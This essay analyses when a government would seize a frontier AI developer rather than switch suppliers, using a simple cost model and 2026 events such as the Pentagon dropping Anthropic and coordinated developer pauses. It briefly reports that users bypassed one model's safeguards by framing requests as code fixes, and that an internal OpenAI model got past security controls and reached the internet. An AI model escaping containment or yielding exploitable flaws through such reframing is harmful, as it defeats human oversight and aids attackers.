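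Let *v* be the value to the state of a capability that a developer has withdrawn. If the state seizes the developer, it has a chance *q* of getting a working capability, at a cost *c* in compensation, lawsuits and damage to other work. It may also gain *d* from making an example of the developer, because other companies become readier to supply. If the state switches to other suppliers instead, it gets a share *s* of the original value. Seizure is then better than switching when

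*qv* + *d* − *c* > *sv*

If *v* is 100, *q* is 0.6, *c* is 20 and *d* is zero, seizure is worth 60 − 20, or 40. It is then better than switching only if other suppliers can provide less than 40 per cent of the value. If they can provide 95 per cent, which is plausible for general office work and analysis after Claude's replacement, switching is worth 95, and seizure would be better only if making an example were worth more than 55.

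Rearranging the inequality shows what stronger demand does:

(*q* − *s*)*v* > *c* − *d*

The value *v* multiplies the difference between *q* and *s*. If seizure is the more reliable way to get the capability, strong enough demand will justify any fixed cost. If other suppliers are more reliable, stronger demand makes seizure a worse choice, because the state would be risking something more valuable. The table gives the advantage of seizure over switching, with *q*, *c* and *d* as before. A negative number means switching is better.

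| Value of the capability | Others supply 20% | Others supply 50% | Others supply 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −15 | −37.5 |
| 100 | 20 | −10 | −55 |
| 400 | 140 | 20 | −160 |

Persistent demand changes the decision only in the middle column, where the state switches if the capability is worth 100 but seizes if it is worth 400. In the right-hand column, no amount of demand would make seizure worthwhile.

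The state also has powers that cost less to use than seizure. Suppose a compulsory order costs 5 and has a 50 per cent chance of producing the capability. If the capability is worth 100, the order has an expected net value of 45, compared with 40 for seizure. If it is worth 400, the figures are 195 and 220. Seizure becomes the better option when the capability is worth more than 150. This matches the 2024 prediction of soft nationalization, in which the government uses lesser powers unless the stakes become very high.

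The same applies to making an example of a firm. The Pentagon pressured other developers by excluding Anthropic, without seizing anything, so only the extra pressure that a seizure would create should count towards *d*.

Thompson's argument should include another term, *r*, for the harm the state sees in leaving a powerful company independent. Seizure removes that harm but switching does not, so *r* is added to *d*. With substitutes at 95 per cent, seizure is worthwhile if *d* and *r* together exceed 55. Officials who believed that a company could soon rival the state might put *r* far above 55, and good substitutes would then not be enough to rule out seizure.

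The model leaves out important factors. Compensation depends on a company's market value, so *c* could be very large for a company like Anthropic. The share *s* also changes over time, as it did while the Pentagon was approving replacements for Claude. An official who needed a model in February 2026 would have had a stronger motive to use force than one who could wait until autumn. Officials also do not always act on calculation. Alexander suspected that Hegseth had a bruised ego, and Judge Lin found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic's speech.

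### How the powers used in 2026 compare

The Pentagon decided to exclude Anthropic and buy elsewhere, which is roughly what the model predicts for a buyer with good substitutes. The June export order is harder to explain with the model, because the government wanted to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from foreigners rather than obtain a capability.

The reported reason was that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to fix a piece of code, which led it to reveal security flaws. Anthropic said other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws if given the same request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found GPT-5.5 (71 per cent) and Mythos (69 per cent) about equal on expert security tasks.

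If Anthropic was right, the replaceability argument also applied to the government's own action, which had cut foreign users off from one supplier while a similar product remained on sale. Seizing Anthropic would have had the same weakness. But equal test scores do not prove that two models are equally dangerous, and Mythos may have been better at finding flaws that span a large body of code.

The proposed shareholdings would have given the government less control than the export order did. Its stake in Intel came with no board seats. A similar stake in OpenAI would have brought in money but no power to decide how the Pentagon could use a model.

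On 29 September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Anthropic signed while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems. Amodei has since written that the accord advocates steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. Such arrangements can reassure officials that they do not need to take over a developer, but may also make it easier for them to learn that it has a model worth seizing.

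Emil Michael has dealt with an uncooperative supplier by having several others on identical terms. In the model, this policy keeps *s* high whichever company leaves. It would fail only if most of the companies withheld the same thing at once.

### When several developers hold back

In the autumn of 2026 the developers started to slow down together, at least in their statements. Their reason was safety, not a wish to deny the military anything. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, which he said did not mean halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

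Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month, after an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It barred any new model that advances the frontier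 from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work.

Both companies asked for limits that would bind their competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and rules on the overall pace of progress. The speed limit would lengthen Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and apply it to every frontier developer. Under the law, regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

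OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. OpenAI also suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and began publishing its own figures.

The restraint was much less complete than these statements suggest. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI, but his company kept selling. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which would make up for part of the delay.

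*'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for a company competing for customers, but a military customer that installs new models slowly might hardly notice it. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, six weeks amounts to about 1.7 points, and it is only a fifth of the time the Pentagon took to remove Claude.

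A joint refusal is also difficult to maintain. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. If four developers could each supply a model, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), and the state would find a seller about one time in three. If each had a 70 per cent chance, the state would find a seller about three times in four. Developers that share the same fear would refuse together more often than this, as Mobay and Occidental did when asked to sell a nerve-gas ingredient.

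### What the state could use instead

Even in a complete pause, the Pentagon would keep the models it already had. It would lose only further improvements, which it could look for elsewhere.

| Substitute | Example in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models already in use | The Pentagon's current models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | No new versions during the pause |
| Developers that keep going | Google, which released Gemini 4 models during the autumn | Disappears if every developer joins |
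| Openly published models | Nvidia's Nemotron, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Usually behind the leaders, and many of the strongest are Chinese |
| A model the state builds | A government laboratory using rented chips | Needs scarce researchers and a long time |
| Foreign suppliers | Mistral, a French developer | Behind the American leaders, and may set conditions of its own |

These would be good enough for most work that the military already does with AI, but much less useful to a government that wanted to stay ahead of China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause by every American developer would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of that lead if Chinese developers kept the same pace. Chinese developers might slow down too, since some of them train their models partly on answers from American models.

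A state would have the strongest reason to seize a finished model that its developer had decided not to release. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so a spy agency could not yet use it. But if a model could break codes in practice and nobody else had one like it, the state could gain that ability at once by copying the weights.

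In the earlier model, suppose such a capability is worth 100, seizure has a 90 per cent chance of success and a cost of 20, and substitutes provide only 10 per cent of the value. Seizure then beats switching to substitutes by 60. If the developer has not yet trained the model, the state would get only rented chips, research records and unhappy staff. If the chance of success is therefore only 30 per cent, seizure has no advantage. Delaying training thus protects a developer from seizure better than finishing a model and storing it. The state may not need to seize a finished model, however, because a company that withholds one from the public can still offer it to government agencies.

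Hegseth and Trump threatened compulsion in February, months before the developers slowed down, over a model that the Pentagon was already using. The best-documented official criticism of the autumn proposals was about competition. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to comply with the new rules and start-ups could not. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), quotes his objection. He was criticising a proposed law, which is much less severe than threatening to take over a model.

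### Pauses the state supports and pauses it opposes

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act are one possible route, because companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. But nobody knows whether slowing down AI would count as national defence.

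If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei wants, the government would be asking developers to wait, so it would have little reason to seize a company unless it broke the rules. The 2024 writers on soft nationalization doubted that Washington would slow development unless rivals such as China agreed to slow down too. Amodei also wants an agreement with China, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents.

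The midterm elections made a law more likely, according to the Business Times, because Democrats won sweeping victories and the public was increasingly worried about AI. But VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The government had so far tolerated the developers' restraint without requiring it.

A law could also increase the state's control over developers. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. An agency might refuse to approve a model for public release while letting the Pentagon use it. Developers who had asked for the law would then have asked for a form of soft nationalization. Amodei's proposal reduces that danger by covering companies' internal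 use as well as public releases, but Congress could easily write an exception for defence.

If the state opposed a pause, it could use antitrust law against the companies for agreeing to it, and place compulsory orders for the models they already sold. It could also seize one developer as a warning to the others. If that made three others resume work, *d* would include most of what all three could supply, and the seizure might be worthwhile even if the seized company never produced another good model. The government might prefer to transfer the company's computing power to a willing competitor, which would be easier than running a laboratory whose researchers wanted to stop.

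The longer such a pause lasted, the stronger the state's motive for seizure would be. After six weeks the state would still have most of its lead over China. After a year it might have none, and existing models would be a poor substitute for one that could match a Chinese rival. But the developers share some of this concern. Amodei says that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every country. Unless China joined in, Anthropic would probably start training again before the government saw any need to force it to.
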